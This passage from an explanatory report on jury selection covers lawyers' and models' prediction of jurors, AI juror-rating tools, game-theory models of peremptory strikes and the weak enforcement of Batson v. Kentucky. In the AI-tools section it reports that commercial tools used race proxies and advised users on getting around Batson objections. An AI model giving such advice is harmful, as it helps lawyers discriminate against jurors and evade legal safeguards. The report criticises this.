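| Nearest-neighbor model | 79.6% |
| Random forest | 81.8% |

The first row follows from the other scores that Murthy and colleagues report, which imply that about 78 of the 137 jurors favored the plaintiff. The consultants therefore beat a guess made without any information by about 12 percentage points, and the better model beat it by about 25. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the consultants scored 0.76 with one another, but their joint predictions scored only about 0.37 against the jurors' actual choices. They seem to have shared a partly correct theory of who favors plaintiffs.

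The comparison favored the models, because they were trained on data from 273 people who had already decided the same case, and the consultants had no such help. A party would have to pay for a mock trial of that size before it could use a similar model. The researchers also excluded people who favored neither side, who would be the hardest for a lawyer to read. One of the most useful questions was which side would have a harder time convincing the juror in a discrimination case, and a judge might not allow it because it comes so close to asking for a verdict. The participants did not deliberate. The result shows that a good questionnaire contains information that experts miss, but the accuracy would probably be lower in a real courtroom.

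### Why thin information leads to stereotypes

A lawyer who must strike someone and has learned almost nothing about the panel will fall back on what is visible. Studies that Ford reviews found that most lawyers relied on two or three stereotyped characteristics, and that the stereotypes differed between countries. Defense lawyers in Queensland, Australia, struck younger and casually dressed jurors, the kind of people American manuals usually advised the defense to keep. Jurors in the two countries may really differ in this way, but it's at least as likely that lawyers in each place had learned different folklore.

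Stereotypes can persist even among lawyers who have no prejudice and reason correctly. Suppose that 60% of people in group A and 40% in group B lean towards the defense, and that the defense lawyer gets one answer from each juror. If 80% of defense-leaning jurors and only 20% of the others give a particular answer, that answer is a strong clue. A member of group B who gives it has a 73% chance of leaning towards the defense, while a member of group A who doesn't give it has a 27% chance. The lawyer will prefer the person from group B because the answer matters more than group membership.

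Now suppose the clue is weak, with 55% of defense-leaning jurors giving the favorable answer compared with 45% of the others. A member of group B who gives the favorable answer now has a 45% chance of leaning towards the defense, and a member of group A who gives the unfavorable one has a 55% chance. The lawyer will prefer everyone in group A to everyone in group B, whatever they say. In Lehmann and Smith's model, an answer outweighs group membership only if its odds ratio is larger than the group's. Here the odds ratio is 2.25 for group membership, 16 for the strong clue and 1.5 for the weak one.

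A court that shortens voir dire to save time, or to stop lawyers from shaping the jury, may make strikes based on race or sex more attractive. Better information about jurors weakens that incentive but gives lawyers more power to select a friendly jury. A court that keeps peremptory strikes has to accept either some discriminatory strikes or some shaping of the jury by lawyers.

The example exaggerates how much group membership usually reveals. Diamond and Hans cite an analysis of many studies in which women were more likely than men to convict in sexual assault cases, but even there the average difference was small. With a gap that small, a juror's answer would outweigh the juror's sex even if it were fairly weak evidence, provided the lawyer could get an answer.

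### Searching for jurors online

Lawyers can research jurors online without showing the other side what they find. The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow in some form, set out the main limits in Formal Opinion 466 of 2014. Unless a court forbids it, a lawyer may look at anything a juror has made public on the internet. The lawyer may not contact the juror or ask to see private posts, and may not get someone else to do so. If a website automatically notifies the juror that the lawyer viewed a page, the association does not count that as contact.

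Lack of time limits this research more than ethics rules do. In the ABA Journal article *AI tools can help litigators pick jurors*, Daniel Wolfe, a consultant at Magna Legal Services, says his team usually gets the list of jurors only on the day of trial. Magna and competitors such as Vijilent therefore use software to collect social media posts and public records quickly. The investigations firm Kroll sells a similar service, which it markets partly as a way to check whether jurors' answers are true.

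A search can reveal that a juror has sued an employer or has already commented on the case. This information is useful and may even support a challenge for cause, but it is less reliable for predicting how someone will vote. Richard Gabriel, who runs a trial consulting company, answered "absolutely not" when the magazine asked whether social media research predicts jurors' decisions. He argued that people post what they want others to see, which may have little to do with how they make decisions or behave in a group. Gabriel sells a competing kind of expertise, but his view is supported by the fact that general background information has been a weak predictor of jurors' votes.

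### AI tools and the evidence for them

Software that rates jurors is older than the current AI boom. JuryQuest, released in 2005, compared seven facts about each juror, including age, sex, race and occupation, with a database of questionnaires and past verdicts. It cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars per trial, and public defenders in four states used it. The company claimed an acquittal rate of 50% in its customers' criminal trials, but Ford noted in 2010 that nobody independent had checked this figure. Even if it was accurate, it would be little evidence that the software worked unless we also knew how strong those cases were or how often the same lawyers won without it.

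Products on sale in 2026 range from record-keeping tools to prediction tools. JurorSearch keeps questionnaires, research, ratings and strikes in one place, according to Stanford CodeX's *JurorSearch*. Momus Analytics scores and ranks jurors, and claims to ignore race, sex, age, religion and national origin. ExposeIQ (2026) advertises a tool that tests a lawyer's account of a case against 16 juror personality types. Other companies use large language models to simulate panels of jurors reacting to a case.

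The public evidence for simulated jurors is thin. The legal software company InfoTrack cites a May 2026 test in which a simulated panel and a live mock jury reached the same verdict, but with only two possible verdicts, a random guess would have had an even chance of matching. InfoTrack also acknowledges that vendors call their own numbers "directional" rather than predictive.

Academic work so far has tested whether simulated jurors behave like people in general, not whether they can predict what a particular juror will do. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) used language models as jurors and found several patterns familiar from psychology. Early impressions persisted, and a statement by the defendant could help or hurt. Even if simulated jurors resemble people in general, they may be useless for deciding which of two prospective jurors to strike. Those in the study also read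 only text and did not deliberate, and their behavior may change whenever a company updates its model.

Murthy and colleagues therefore provide the best evidence that software can sort individual jurors, and they used simple models trained on real people's answers. The evidence may not be fully independent, because the lead author, Ashwin Murthy, has the same name as the founder of the startup Jurypicks. ABA Journal reported in 2023 that Jurypicks was developing juror analytics around a wrongful-termination case. The paper declares no conflicts of interest.

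Software may also discriminate in ways that are hard to detect. Serra's *Stacking the Deck* (2026) analyzed commercial tools and found they relied on zip codes, surnames and patterns of speech, all of which can stand in for race. In her tests, the tools also gave users advice on getting around Batson objections. In the study by Murthy and colleagues, adding race and gender to the models did not improve their accuracy, which suggests that a lawyer gains little from using them openly. But the most important question in the better model was whether diversity initiatives give some groups an unfair advantage. Black and white jurors may well answer that question differently on average, and the researchers did not check whether the model would have removed more of one group than the other.

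The American Bar Association addressed such tools in Formal Opinion 517, issued in July 2025. Under the opinion, a lawyer who makes an unlawful strike on the advice of a client, consultant or program commits misconduct if the lawyer knew or should have known the strike was unlawful. According to ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology*, lawyers who use a ranking program must make a reasonable effort to understand in general how it works. That requirement probably won't expose much discrimination, because a lawyer can understand that a program weighs hundreds of public records without being able to tell that its rankings correlate with race.

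Intuition is no easier to examine than a program. The Daily Record (2025) raised the same concern about Maryland lawyers who strike jurors on gut feeling after the state's expanded voir dire. An auditor can at least rerun a program with different names and zip codes, which isn't possible with a hunch.

### Who can afford to know

A full consulting engagement can cost tens of thousands of dollars or more, which public defenders and small firms can rarely afford. This inequality matters because each side's strikes can offset the other's. When both sides are about equally well informed about the jurors, many of their gains cancel out, although their strikes would still change the jury even if both could read every juror perfectly. When only one side is well informed, the jury becomes more favorable to that side. This happened in Lehmann and Smith's data when the defense had the better lawyer,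 and a court that looked only at the jurors' race would not have noticed it.

Cheap software might narrow the gap, which is partly why Serra opposes a ban. It would help most with searching public records, where the main cost used to be paying for somebody's time. It is harder to make predicting votes cheap, because the best predictors are jurors' attitudes to the specific case, and somebody has to measure them. A public defender may be able to afford a model like the one that beat the consultants, but probably couldn't afford to collect training data from 273 mock jurors, as that model required.

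## How strikes change the panel: procedures, strategy and arithmetic

Economists have modeled jury selection by two sides that can judge every juror's leanings perfectly, which separates the effects of strikes from those of lawyers' mistakes. In these models, strikes are very good at keeping people with unusual leanings off a jury, especially under the struck procedure. They also tend to remove small groups that favor one side and to enlarge whichever majority the random draw produced.

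### A game between prosecution and defense

*Optimal Jury Selection* (Brams and Davis, 1978) models jury selection as a game in which jurors come up one at a time and each side accepts or strikes them. *Exclusion of Extreme Jurors and Minority Representation* (Moro and Van der Linden, 2022) adds the struck procedure and divides the population into a majority and a minority.

Each juror *i* has a probability *c*ᵢ of voting to convict. Both sides learn this number exactly when they question the juror, and before that they know only how the numbers are distributed in each group. Conviction requires a unanimous jury, and the two sides treat the jurors' votes as independent, so they expect a jury of twelve to convict with probability

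*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*₁₂.

The prosecution wants this product to be high and the defense wants it to be low. Each side cares about a juror's group only because one group may lean further towards conviction than the other.

If the chance of conviction is the product of each juror's chance of voting to convict, a single juror can change it greatly. When all twelve jurors have a 90% chance of voting to convict, the chance of conviction is 28%. Replacing one of them with someone who has a 10% chance cuts it to 3%.

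### Best play under each procedure

Under the struck procedure, each side's best strategy is to strike the people least favorable to it. Suppose the jury has twelve seats and each side has six strikes, so the panel needs 24 people. The prosecution strikes the six people least likely to convict, the defense strikes the six most likely to, and the middle twelve serve. The result is the same whether the two sides take turns or strike at the same time, and neither has any reason to save a strike.

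Under strike-and-replace, which Ford describes as the more common procedure, a lawyer who strikes a juror doesn't know who will come next, and the replacement may be worse. Ford repeats a North Carolina lawyer's story about selecting a jury for a malpractice case against a cardiologist. The lawyer struck a nurse, and a physician's husband took her place. The lawyer struck him too, and was then out of strikes when the next person turned out to be a cardiology student. By then the lawyer wanted the nurse back.

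Brams and Davis solved this version of the game by working backwards from the last seat. Let *V*(*k*, *d*, *p*) be the expected probability of conviction when *k* seats are open, the defense has *d* strikes left and the prosecution has *p*. If both sides accept a juror with probability *c*, the expected result is *c* × *V*(*k* − 1, *d*, *p*). If the defense strikes the juror, it is *V*(*k*, *d* − 1, *p*). The defense should therefore strike when

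*c* > *V*(*k*, *d* − 1, *p*) / *V*(*k* − 1, *d*, *p*),

and the prosecution should strike when

*c* < *V*(*k*, *d*, *p* − 1) / *V*(*k* − 1, *d*, *p*).

The prosecution's threshold is always below the defense's, so the two sides never want to strike the same person, and both accept everyone between the two thresholds.

These thresholds change as seats fill and strikes run out. When both sides have *s* strikes left and *x* seats are open, Ford's rough rule is to strike anyone in the worst *s*/(2*s* + *x*) of the population. With ten strikes each and twelve open seats, that is the worst 31%. If each side has used eight of its ten strikes and ten seats are still open, it is only the worst 14%. A side might therefore accept a juror late in selection whom it would have struck earlier. A side with fewer strikes left than its opponent may also accept a fairly bad juror to save a strike for a terrible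 one.

Lawyers can sometimes see who is next on the list. Ford describes a 1974 Maryland case in which one seat was open, the defense had three strikes left and the prosecution had none. The defense preferred the fourth person, so it struck the first three. The clerk then skipped three names and called the seventh.

### An example with one juror

Moro and Van der Linden illustrate the difference between the procedures with an example in which the jury has one member and each side has one strike. The minority makes up 10% of the population. Minority jurors' probabilities of convicting are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and majority jurors' between 0.5 and 1. A random draw seats a minority juror 10% of the time.

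Under the struck procedure, three people appear and the middle one serves. If only one of them belongs to the minority, the prosecution strikes that person. A minority juror can serve only if at least two of the three belong to the minority, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or about 3%.

Under strike-and-replace, the prosecution must decide whether to strike the first juror without seeing the others. The average person in this population has a 0.70 chance of voting to convict. Once the prosecution has used its strike, the defense can still replace anyone above 0.70, which lowers the expected chance of conviction to about 0.62. The prosecution therefore strikes the first juror only if that juror is below 0.62. By similar reasoning, the defense strikes the first juror only if that juror is above a level slightly under 0.8.

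There are two ways for a minority juror to get through:

- The prosecution strikes the first juror, which happens 31% of the time. The second juror may then belong to the minority (10%), and the defense accepts. Otherwise the defense may strike the second juror (54%), and the third, who serves automatically, may belong to the minority (10%). Overall this route has a chance of about 5%.
- The defense strikes the first juror (38%), the prosecution strikes the second (46%), and the third belongs to the minority (10%). This route has a chance of just under 2%.

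Together they give 6.6%, more than twice the figure for the struck procedure but well below the 10% of a random draw. The minority does better than under the struck procedure because the prosecution sometimes uses its strike too early. It may remove a majority juror at 0.55 and have none left when a minority juror at 0.2 appears. Under the struck procedure, it would have seen both before choosing and removed the minority juror.

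The same mistakes let through more jurors at the extreme. In 3.3% of cases, strike-and-replace seats someone from the 5% of the population least willing to convict. The struck procedure does so less than half as often.

### Twelve jurors and six strikes a side

Moro and Van der Linden then simulated 50,000 juries of twelve for each of several populations, with six strikes a side. They used three levels of polarization. Under extreme polarization, the average minority juror has a 17% chance of voting to convict and the average majority juror 83%. These chances are 33% and 67% under moderate polarization, and 43% and 57% under mild.

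With a minority of 25%, over 70% of randomly drawn juries included at least one person from the tenth of the population least willing to convict. The share was 27% to 29% under strike-and-replace, depending on polarization, and less than 1% under the struck procedure.

The figure for the struck procedure can be calculated without a simulation. The prosecution removes the six lowest people on the panel, so someone from the bottom tenth can serve only if at least seven of the 24 come from that tenth. The chance of that is 0.7% whatever the population looks like. The strike-and-replace figure depends on the thresholds, which depend on the assumed population, but it barely changed across the three populations the researchers tried.

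The results for minorities vary much more. The table shows the share of juries with at least one minority juror.

| Minority share of population | Polarization | Random draw | Strike-and-replace | Struck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Extreme | 72% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | Moderate | 72% | 47% | 38% |
| 10% | Mild | 72% | 67% | 64% |
| 25% | Extreme | 97% | 57% | 45% |
| 25% | Moderate | 97% | 88% | 84% |
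| 25% | Mild | 97% | 96% | 95% |

In the first row, the exact figures are 17.1% for strike-and-replace and 2.3% for the struck procedure. A court that switched from the struck procedure to strike-and-replace would seat a minority juror about seven times as often, but would recover only about 15 of the 70 percentage points lost to strikes. When polarization is mild, the choice of procedure makes little difference.

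In this model, polarization refers to the lawyers' beliefs about the two groups. If both sides wrongly think that a minority strongly favors the defense, they will use their strikes as if it did, and its members will still disappear from juries.

Gordon Bermant, who studied jury selection around 1981, thought the struck procedure was always preferable because it gives lawyers more information. Some judges in a 1994 survey preferred strike-and-replace because they thought a lawyer who can't see the replacement finds it harder to remove jurors by race. The simulations support Bermant's view on excluding extreme jurors, but they support the judges' view on minority representation only where lawyers expect the groups to vote very differently.

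### Where the ranking reverses

Moro and Van der Linden prove less than the simulations might suggest. They prove that the struck procedure seats fewer extreme jurors than strike-and-replace if "extreme" is defined far enough out in the tail, but how far depends on the population. Their proof that strike-and-replace seats more minority jurors applies when the minority is very small and its leanings barely overlap with the majority's. The simulations suggest that this result often holds for minorities of up to 25%.

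The ranking can reverse when the minority isn't at the edge of the distribution. Suppose jurors' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the jury is again one person. The struck procedure is less likely than strike-and-replace to seat a juror below about 0.25 and more likely to seat one just above it, so it would better represent a minority concentrated between 0.2 and 0.3.

Strikes can even increase a minority's representation on juries. In *Institutional Design of Criminal Justice Processes*, Huey (2024) models a minority whose views fall between those of two majority camps, one friendlier to the prosecution than the other. The prosecution and defense each strike jurors from the majority camp less favorable to them, so minority jurors serve more often than they would in a random draw. Huey thinks this could happen in the United States, because in a 2021 survey 38% of Black Americans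 wanted more local spending on police, compared with 32% of white Democrats and 64% of white Republicans.

Huey also shows that a jury can lean less towards conviction than its racial makeup suggests. Suppose a panel has one minority member who strongly favors acquittal, one majority member who mildly favors it and another who favors conviction. The prosecution strikes the first and the defense strikes the third, so the second serves. No minority member is on the jury, but the prosecution used its strike on one and could not also remove the majority member who mildly favors acquittal.

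Strike-and-replace can also seat more extreme jurors than a random draw. Moro and Van der Linden found this in a one-juror example where three quarters of the population had at most a 10% chance of voting to convict and everyone else had at least a 90% chance. The prosecution usually uses its strike on the first juror, and then only the defense has one left. They did not find the effect in any of the more balanced populations they simulated. For groups of equal size, such as men and women, the two procedures gave almost the same average representation, with a gap of two percentage points under extreme polarization.

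The number of strikes may matter more than the procedure. With more strikes, both procedures seat fewer extreme jurors and fewer minority jurors, but the number of extreme jurors falls much faster under the struck procedure. Moro and Van der Linden ran one set of simulations with a 20% minority and moderate polarization. For every strike-and-replace system with two to eighteen strikes a side, they found a struck procedure with fewer strikes that seated fewer extreme jurors and more minority jurors. This doesn't hold for every population, but it suggests that a court worried about both problems should consider showing the lawyers the whole panel and giving them fewer strikes.

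### Equal strikes enlarge a majority

Giving both sides the same number of strikes can increase the majority's share of the jury. Suppose 15 of the 24 people on a panel lean towards conviction and nine lean towards acquittal. If each side strikes six people who lean the other way, the jury splits nine to three. The majority still leads by six people, but six is a quarter of the panel and half of the jury. If the panel had started at 18 to six, all 12 jurors would lean towards conviction.

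Flanagan (2015), in *Peremptory Challenges and Jury Selection*, proved that strikes make juries drawn entirely from one side of the spectrum more likely under both common procedures. He also proved that no way of arranging strikes clearly avoids the problem. By Moro and Van der Linden's formula for the struck procedure, all twelve jurors come from below the population's median only if at least 18 of the 24 panel members do. The chance of that is 1.1%, compared with 0.02% for twelve people drawn at random. Strikes also raise the chance that at least nine of the twelve come from the same side of the median, whether above or below, from 15% to 31%.

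Strike-and-replace has a less consistent effect. In Moro and Van der Linden's simulations, it produced lopsided juries more often than a random draw in some settings and less often in others.

Ford calculated how much the average jury changes when each side has the same number of strikes and lawyers know how every prospective juror will vote. The averages below are for six strikes a side.

| Share of population that would convict | Jurors for conviction, random draw | Jurors for conviction, after strikes |
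|---|---|---|
| 55% | 6.6 | 7.2 |
| 65% | 7.8 | 9.4 |
| 75% | 9.0 | 11.2 |

The effect nearly disappears in Ford's other model, where jurors have only tendencies rather than firm views. The average juror's chance of voting to convict rises from 55.6% to 55.9%, while the spread among jurors falls by about half. All twelve jurors may come from the same side of the median, but most are close to it. One-sided juries are therefore a serious problem mainly when jurors have firm views before they deliberate.

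Flanagan found that giving both sides the same number of strikes helps the prosecution if conviction requires unanimity and jurors' leanings are symmetrical. A likely reason is that the prosecution needs twelve matching votes, and one-sided juries are more likely to produce them. The result depends on counting a deadlocked jury as a defense win, although prosecutors can often retry the defendant. Still, it gives some support to *Asymmetry as Fairness* (Roberts 2015), which argues against the trend towards equal numbers.

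Strikes preserve the majority's lead, so they cannot undo an unlucky draw. In *Down to the Last Strike*, Kostyshak and Sukhatme (2025) found evidence from a large Florida county that the random makeup of the panel still affected verdicts after lawyers had used their strikes.

### Removing a small group

Equal numbers also give the two sides unequal power when the groups they want to remove differ in size. If a minority makes up a share *r* of the population, the chance that a panel of 24 has no more than six of its members is

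P(*M* ≤ 6) = Σ C(24, *k*) *r*ᵏ (1 − *r*)²⁴⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = 0 to 6,

where C(24, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from 24. Whenever this happens, a side with six strikes can remove the whole group.

| Minority share | Average number on a panel of 24 | Six strikes can remove them all | A random jury of twelve has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 99% | 28% |
| 20% | 4.8 | 81% | 7% |
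| 30% | 7.2 | 39% | 1% |
| 40% | 9.6 | 10% | 0.2% |

When one side strikes minority members from the panel, the other side can do very little in reply. If the panel has three minority members and 21 majority members, the prosecution can strike all three minority members and still have three strikes left. The defense can strike six majority members, but other majority members will take their places.

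The table shows what a side could do if it tried to strike the whole group and nobody stopped it. The law forbids doing this by race or sex, but the same arithmetic applies to any recognizable minority, including people who distrust the police. Lawyers also use strikes for other purposes, and observed strike rates fall well short of total removal. *Achieving Diversity on the Jury* (Diamond et al., 2009) found that strikes in 277 civil trials were related to jurors' race, but that the two sides' strikes cancelled out and left the overall makeup of juries unchanged.

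A court can weaken strikes without reducing their number by keeping more people on the panel than it needs. Ford gives the example of 60 people and twelve strikes a side. If the court has put the panel in order, only the first 36 can serve, and each side can remove a third of them. If the court draws the jury at random from everyone left after the strikes, all 60 have a chance of serving, and each side can remove only a fifth. Defendants in a federal drug case objected to an unordered panel that had 63 people when 56 would have been enough. In 2000 an appeals court found no error that required a new trial.

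In *Selecting Proportional Juries*, Takatsuji (2026) proves that no system of strikes alone can guarantee proportional representation, except when the panel or jury is very small. In his example, a panel of 100 has 70 blue and 30 red members, the jury has ten seats, and each side has 45 strikes. The side that prefers blue jurors can strike all 30 reds. Some legal scholars would instead let each side choose jurors, but this can overrepresent the minority. With five choices each, the side that prefers red jurors can fill half the jury with them.

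Takatsuji's solution mixes choices and strikes. For a jury of twelve from a panel of 24, the number of strikes one side has used must never differ by more than one from the number of jurors the other side has chosen. Each side ranks the whole panel, then always chooses the highest-ranked person still available and strikes the lowest. A side that wants jurors from a particular group can then secure at least five if the group has ten members on the panel, and at least one if it has three.

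The guarantee protects only groups that one of the parties wants on the jury. It also defeats much of the purpose of strikes, since each side would choose the people most favorable to it, who are often the extreme jurors that strikes would have removed.

### How far the assumptions hold

The assumption that both sides share perfect information is false, since opposing lawyers in the New York trials often struck the same person. Flanagan (2018), in *Race, Gender, and Juries*, found that North Carolina lawyers adjusted their strikes to the panel's racial and gender makeup, as the theory predicts. But they were responding to visible traits, and lawyers generally predict jurors' votes poorly.

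Strikes look worse than they do in the model when lawyers have poor information about jurors. If lawyers' strikes were unrelated to jurors' real leanings, about 72% of juries would still include someone from the tenth of the population least willing to convict, the same as in a random draw. The model's figure of less than 1% is therefore a best case. But lawyers who can't tell how people will vote can usually still see their apparent race and sex, so they can still remove members of a visible minority. Poor information thus reduces the main benefit of strikes more than it reduces their main harm.

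The two sides' errors in choosing whom to strike may not cancel out. Revesz (2016), in *Ideological Imbalance and the Peremptory Challenge*, argues that liberal jurors are easier to recognize from their demographic profile than conservative ones. Lawyers trying to remove liberals would then succeed more often than lawyers trying to remove conservatives, and juries would become more conservative even if both sides had the same number of strikes and equal skill.

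The model also leaves out deliberation, which makes it a poor guide to verdicts. Ford cites a conviction rate of 84% in federal jury trials from 1989 to 2002. If all cases were alike and jurors voted independently, each juror would need a 98.6% chance of voting to convict to produce that rate, and at least 84% of juries would be unanimous on the first ballot. Most real juries start divided, so many jurors must change their votes during deliberation.

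The results for the struck procedure mostly hold despite this problem. They require only that the two sides rank jurors in opposite orders, and each side would still strike the bottom of its list if it used some other measure of a good jury instead of the product. The strike-and-replace results are less robust because their thresholds are calculated from the product. Both sets of results could fail if some jurors are much more persuasive than others during deliberation. A lawyer might then strike a moderately hostile juror who seems likely to lead the discussion and accept a more hostile one who will probably stay quiet.

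## Batson v. Kentucky: the three-step test and why it rarely blocks a strike

One side can often strike every member of a small minority from a panel. The Constitution forbids strikes based on race or sex, but a judge can enforce the ban only by working out why a lawyer struck someone. The main evidence is the lawyer's own explanation, and at first almost any explanation is enough. In published counts from North Carolina, California, Arizona and Mississippi, appeals courts upheld fewer than 5% of claims that a strike was discriminatory.

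### From *Swain* to *Batson*

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Robert Swain's conviction in 1965, even though no Black man had served on a trial jury in Talladega County, Alabama, since about 1950. Black men made up 26% of the county's men over 21 when Swain was tried, and criminal panels included six or seven Black men on average. The Court told judges to presume that a prosecutor was using strikes to get a fair jury, even if the strikes removed every Black panel member and the defendant alleged that race was the reason. Only proof that the prosecutor had removed Black jurors "in case after case", whatever the crime and whoever the defendant, might overcome the presumption.

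Swain had no such proof, because defense lawyers in the county had also struck Black jurors and the record did not show which side had struck which jurors. Later defendants had the same problem. They needed to know the race of everyone on many old panels and which side had struck each person, and some courts had recorded neither.

At James Batson's burglary trial in Kentucky, the judge said the parties could "strike anybody they want to", and the prosecutor struck all four Black members of the panel. Kentucky's rules on jurors and strikes imply a list of 28 names. Six random strikes from that list would remove all four about once in 1,400 trials.

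In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), seven of the nine justices rejected what they called *Swain*'s "crippling burden of proof". A defendant could now rely entirely on what happened at his own trial. The judge handles an objection in three steps:

1. The defendant points to facts that suggest the prosecutor struck jurors because of race, such as a pattern of strikes or the questions the prosecutor asked.
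2. The prosecutor gives a neutral reason for each strike. It can be weaker than a ground for a challenge for cause, but the prosecutor may not simply deny discriminating, or argue that Black jurors would favor a Black defendant.
3. The judge decides whether the defendant has proved purposeful discrimination.

The justices left the detailed procedure to trial judges. They also told appeals courts to give the judge's finding "great deference", because it depends mostly on whether the judge believed the prosecutor.

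### Defendants, civil parties and sex

The Court reasoned in *Batson* that striking a juror because of race harms the excluded juror and public confidence in the courts, as well as the defendant. On that reasoning, it soon extended the rule beyond Black defendants. In *Powers v. Ohio* (1991), the Court let a white defendant object to strikes against Black jurors. It applied the rule to civil trials the same year in *Edmonson v. Leesville Concrete*, and to strikes by criminal defendants in *Georgia v. McCollum* (1992). The Constitution mostly restrains governments rather than private people, but the Court held that a private party who strikes a juror uses a power that the state created and the judge enforces.

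*J.E.B. v. Alabama* (1994) extended *Batson* to strikes based on sex. Alabama had sued a man for child support. Because only ten of the 33 remaining panel members were men, the state could remove nearly all of them with nine of its ten strikes. The father used all but one of his strikes on women, but all twelve jurors were women.

The Court did not extend the rule to occupation, age, politics, marital status or appearance. Lawyers can therefore still lawfully strike jurors for many traits, several of which are more common in one race than in another.

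### Too few strikes to form a pattern

Many objections fail at the first step because one trial contains too few strikes to reveal much. Suppose the panel has 24 members, four of them Black, and a prosecutor picks six people to strike without regard to race. The chance that exactly *k* of the four are among them is

P(*k*) = C(4, *k*) × C(20, 6 − *k*) / C(24, 6).

| Black panel members struck | Chance if race played no part |
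|---|---|
| At least one | 71% |
| At least two | 25% |
| At least three | 3.5% |
| All four | 0.1% |

If a prosecutor makes all six strikes at random, they will remove at least two of the four Black panel members in a quarter of trials. A judge who waits until three have been removed before suspecting discrimination would rarely suspect an innocent prosecutor, but would miss most guilty ones. If a prosecutor strikes one of the four because of race and makes the other five strikes at random, three or more of the four are removed only 11% of the time.

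Justice Thurgood Marshall voted with the majority in *Batson* in 1986, but he warned in a separate opinion that prosecutors could go on discriminating if they kept it to an "acceptable" level.

Some judges made the first step harder. In *Johnson v. California* (2005), the prosecutor used three of 12 strikes to remove all three Black people among the 43 eligible panel members. Twelve random strikes would remove all three less than 2% of the time. The trial judge thought the question was close but did not ask the prosecutor to explain the strikes. California's courts required the defendant to show at this step that discrimination was more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that standard and held that the defendant needs only facts that allow an inference of discrimination.

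Evidence from several juries is much clearer than evidence from one, as the six trials of Curtis Flowers in Mississippi show. Across those trials, District Attorney Doug Evans struck 41 of the 42 Black panel members he could have struck, according to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Rules for Man on Mississippi Death Row* (2026). If he had decided each strike by tossing a coin, the chance of striking at least 41 would have been about 1 in 100 billion. In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction from the sixth trial 7–2 and held that judges must consider a prosecutor's history.

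At the sixth trial, Evans struck five of the six Black prospective jurors. According to APM Reports' *Curtis Flowers trial six jury selection*, he accepted one Black juror among the first four people he considered, then used his first strike on Carolyn Wright, a Black woman. The Supreme Court observed that a prosecutor might accept one Black juror to disguise the reason for striking the others.

Few defendants have six trials to compare. If a prosecutor strikes two of four Black panel members in each of ten trials, the pattern would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. But each defendant has a different lawyer, who sees only one of those trials, where the strikes look ordinary. *Batson* freed defendants from having to collect records across cases, which most could not do, but it left them relying on the usually weak evidence of a single trial.

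### Reasons that need not be good

*Batson* required a neutral reason "related to the particular case to be tried". In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), the Court gave up most of that requirement. A Missouri prosecutor said he had struck a Black man because of his long hair, mustache and beard. The Court held that a reason at the second step need not be "persuasive, or even plausible", as long as it isn't itself racial. This made the second step almost impossible to fail, though the judge can still disbelieve a silly reason at the third.

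A reason can also be legally neutral even if it removes more jurors of one ethnicity than another. In *Hernandez v. New York* (1991), a prosecutor said he struck Latino panel members because he doubted that Spanish speakers would accept the official translation of testimony. The Supreme Court allowed the strikes because the stated reason was not ethnicity. The trial judge could consider the reason's greater effect on Latino jurors as evidence of intentional discrimination, but that effect alone did not make the strikes unlawful.

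Our Tupelo's *A Mississippi death penalty jury was seated. With one Black juror* gives examples that Mississippi Today reporters collected from about 60 appeals and petitions between 2015 and 2025. Prosecutors struck Black panel members for having dyed red hair, frowning, giving off a bad "vibe" and sharing a surname with someone who had a conviction. One prosecutor struck an IT manager on the theory that IT people are not perceptive. Another struck a woman partly because she lived in a small, mostly Black community where his office had prosecuted several people for drugs.

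Some of these reasons may have been sincere. Lawyers who must strike somebody but have little information fall back on details like hair and frowns, and defense lawyers in the same files gave equally flimsy reasons for striking white people, including a cattle farmer who owned a lot of property. So a bad reason is weaker evidence of a lie here than in most other settings. Peremptory strikes exist so that lawyers can act on hunches, and a judge can't easily tell whether a hunch is about the person or their race.

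Other reasons are hard to separate from race. Willie Manning's challenge to his 1994 capital trial was before the Mississippi Supreme Court in September 2026. According to the ACLU of Mississippi, a civil liberties group that supports him, prosecutors struck six of nine Black panel members, and their reasons included that panel members read *Ebony* or *Jet*, magazines written for Black readers.

### Deciding what a lawyer was thinking

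At the third step, the judge can block a strike only by finding that the stated reason was a pretext. That usually means telling a lawyer in open court that the explanation was false, and the lawyer may be a prosecutor who appears before the same judge every week. Nobody has to produce documents or testify. If the lawyer says that a juror looked hostile or inattentive, the transcript will not show otherwise. In *Thaler v. Haynes* (2010), the Supreme Court let a conviction stand where the judge who accepted such a reason had not watched the questioning.

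Lawyers can also prepare race-neutral reasons in advance. In 1987, a Philadelphia prosecutor named Jack McMahon made a training video in which he advised colleagues to question Black panel members at length and write down something they could later cite as a reason for a strike. In the 1990s, prosecutors at a training course in North Carolina received a one-page handout of "Batson justifications", such as clothing, posture, attitude and lack of eye contact. An Illinois appeals court joked in 1996 that new prosecutors surely received a manual of handy race-neutral explanations.

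A judge who hears a reason from a prepared list of reasons learns very little, because an honest lawyer and a dishonest one can both recite it. The list does not prove that a particular lawyer lied, since a cautious prosecutor who strikes people for lawful reasons would also want to know how to explain the strikes.

In 2007, Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton tested a different possibility, that lawyers may discriminate while believing their own explanations. College students, law students and practicing lawyers played the prosecutor in the trial of a Black defendant. They had one strike left and had to choose between two prospective jurors, a journalist who had written about police misconduct and an advertising executive who distrusted statistics. A prosecutor could have reason to worry about either, and the researchers used photographs to vary which man was Black.

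Participants had to strike one of the two men. They struck the journalist 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was white, and the executive 47% of the time when he was Black and 23% when he was white. Each man was therefore 24 percentage points more likely to be struck when he was Black. Very few participants mentioned race in explaining their choice. They cited the journalist's police articles or the executive's distrust of statistics, and gave each concern more weight when the man it applied to was Black.

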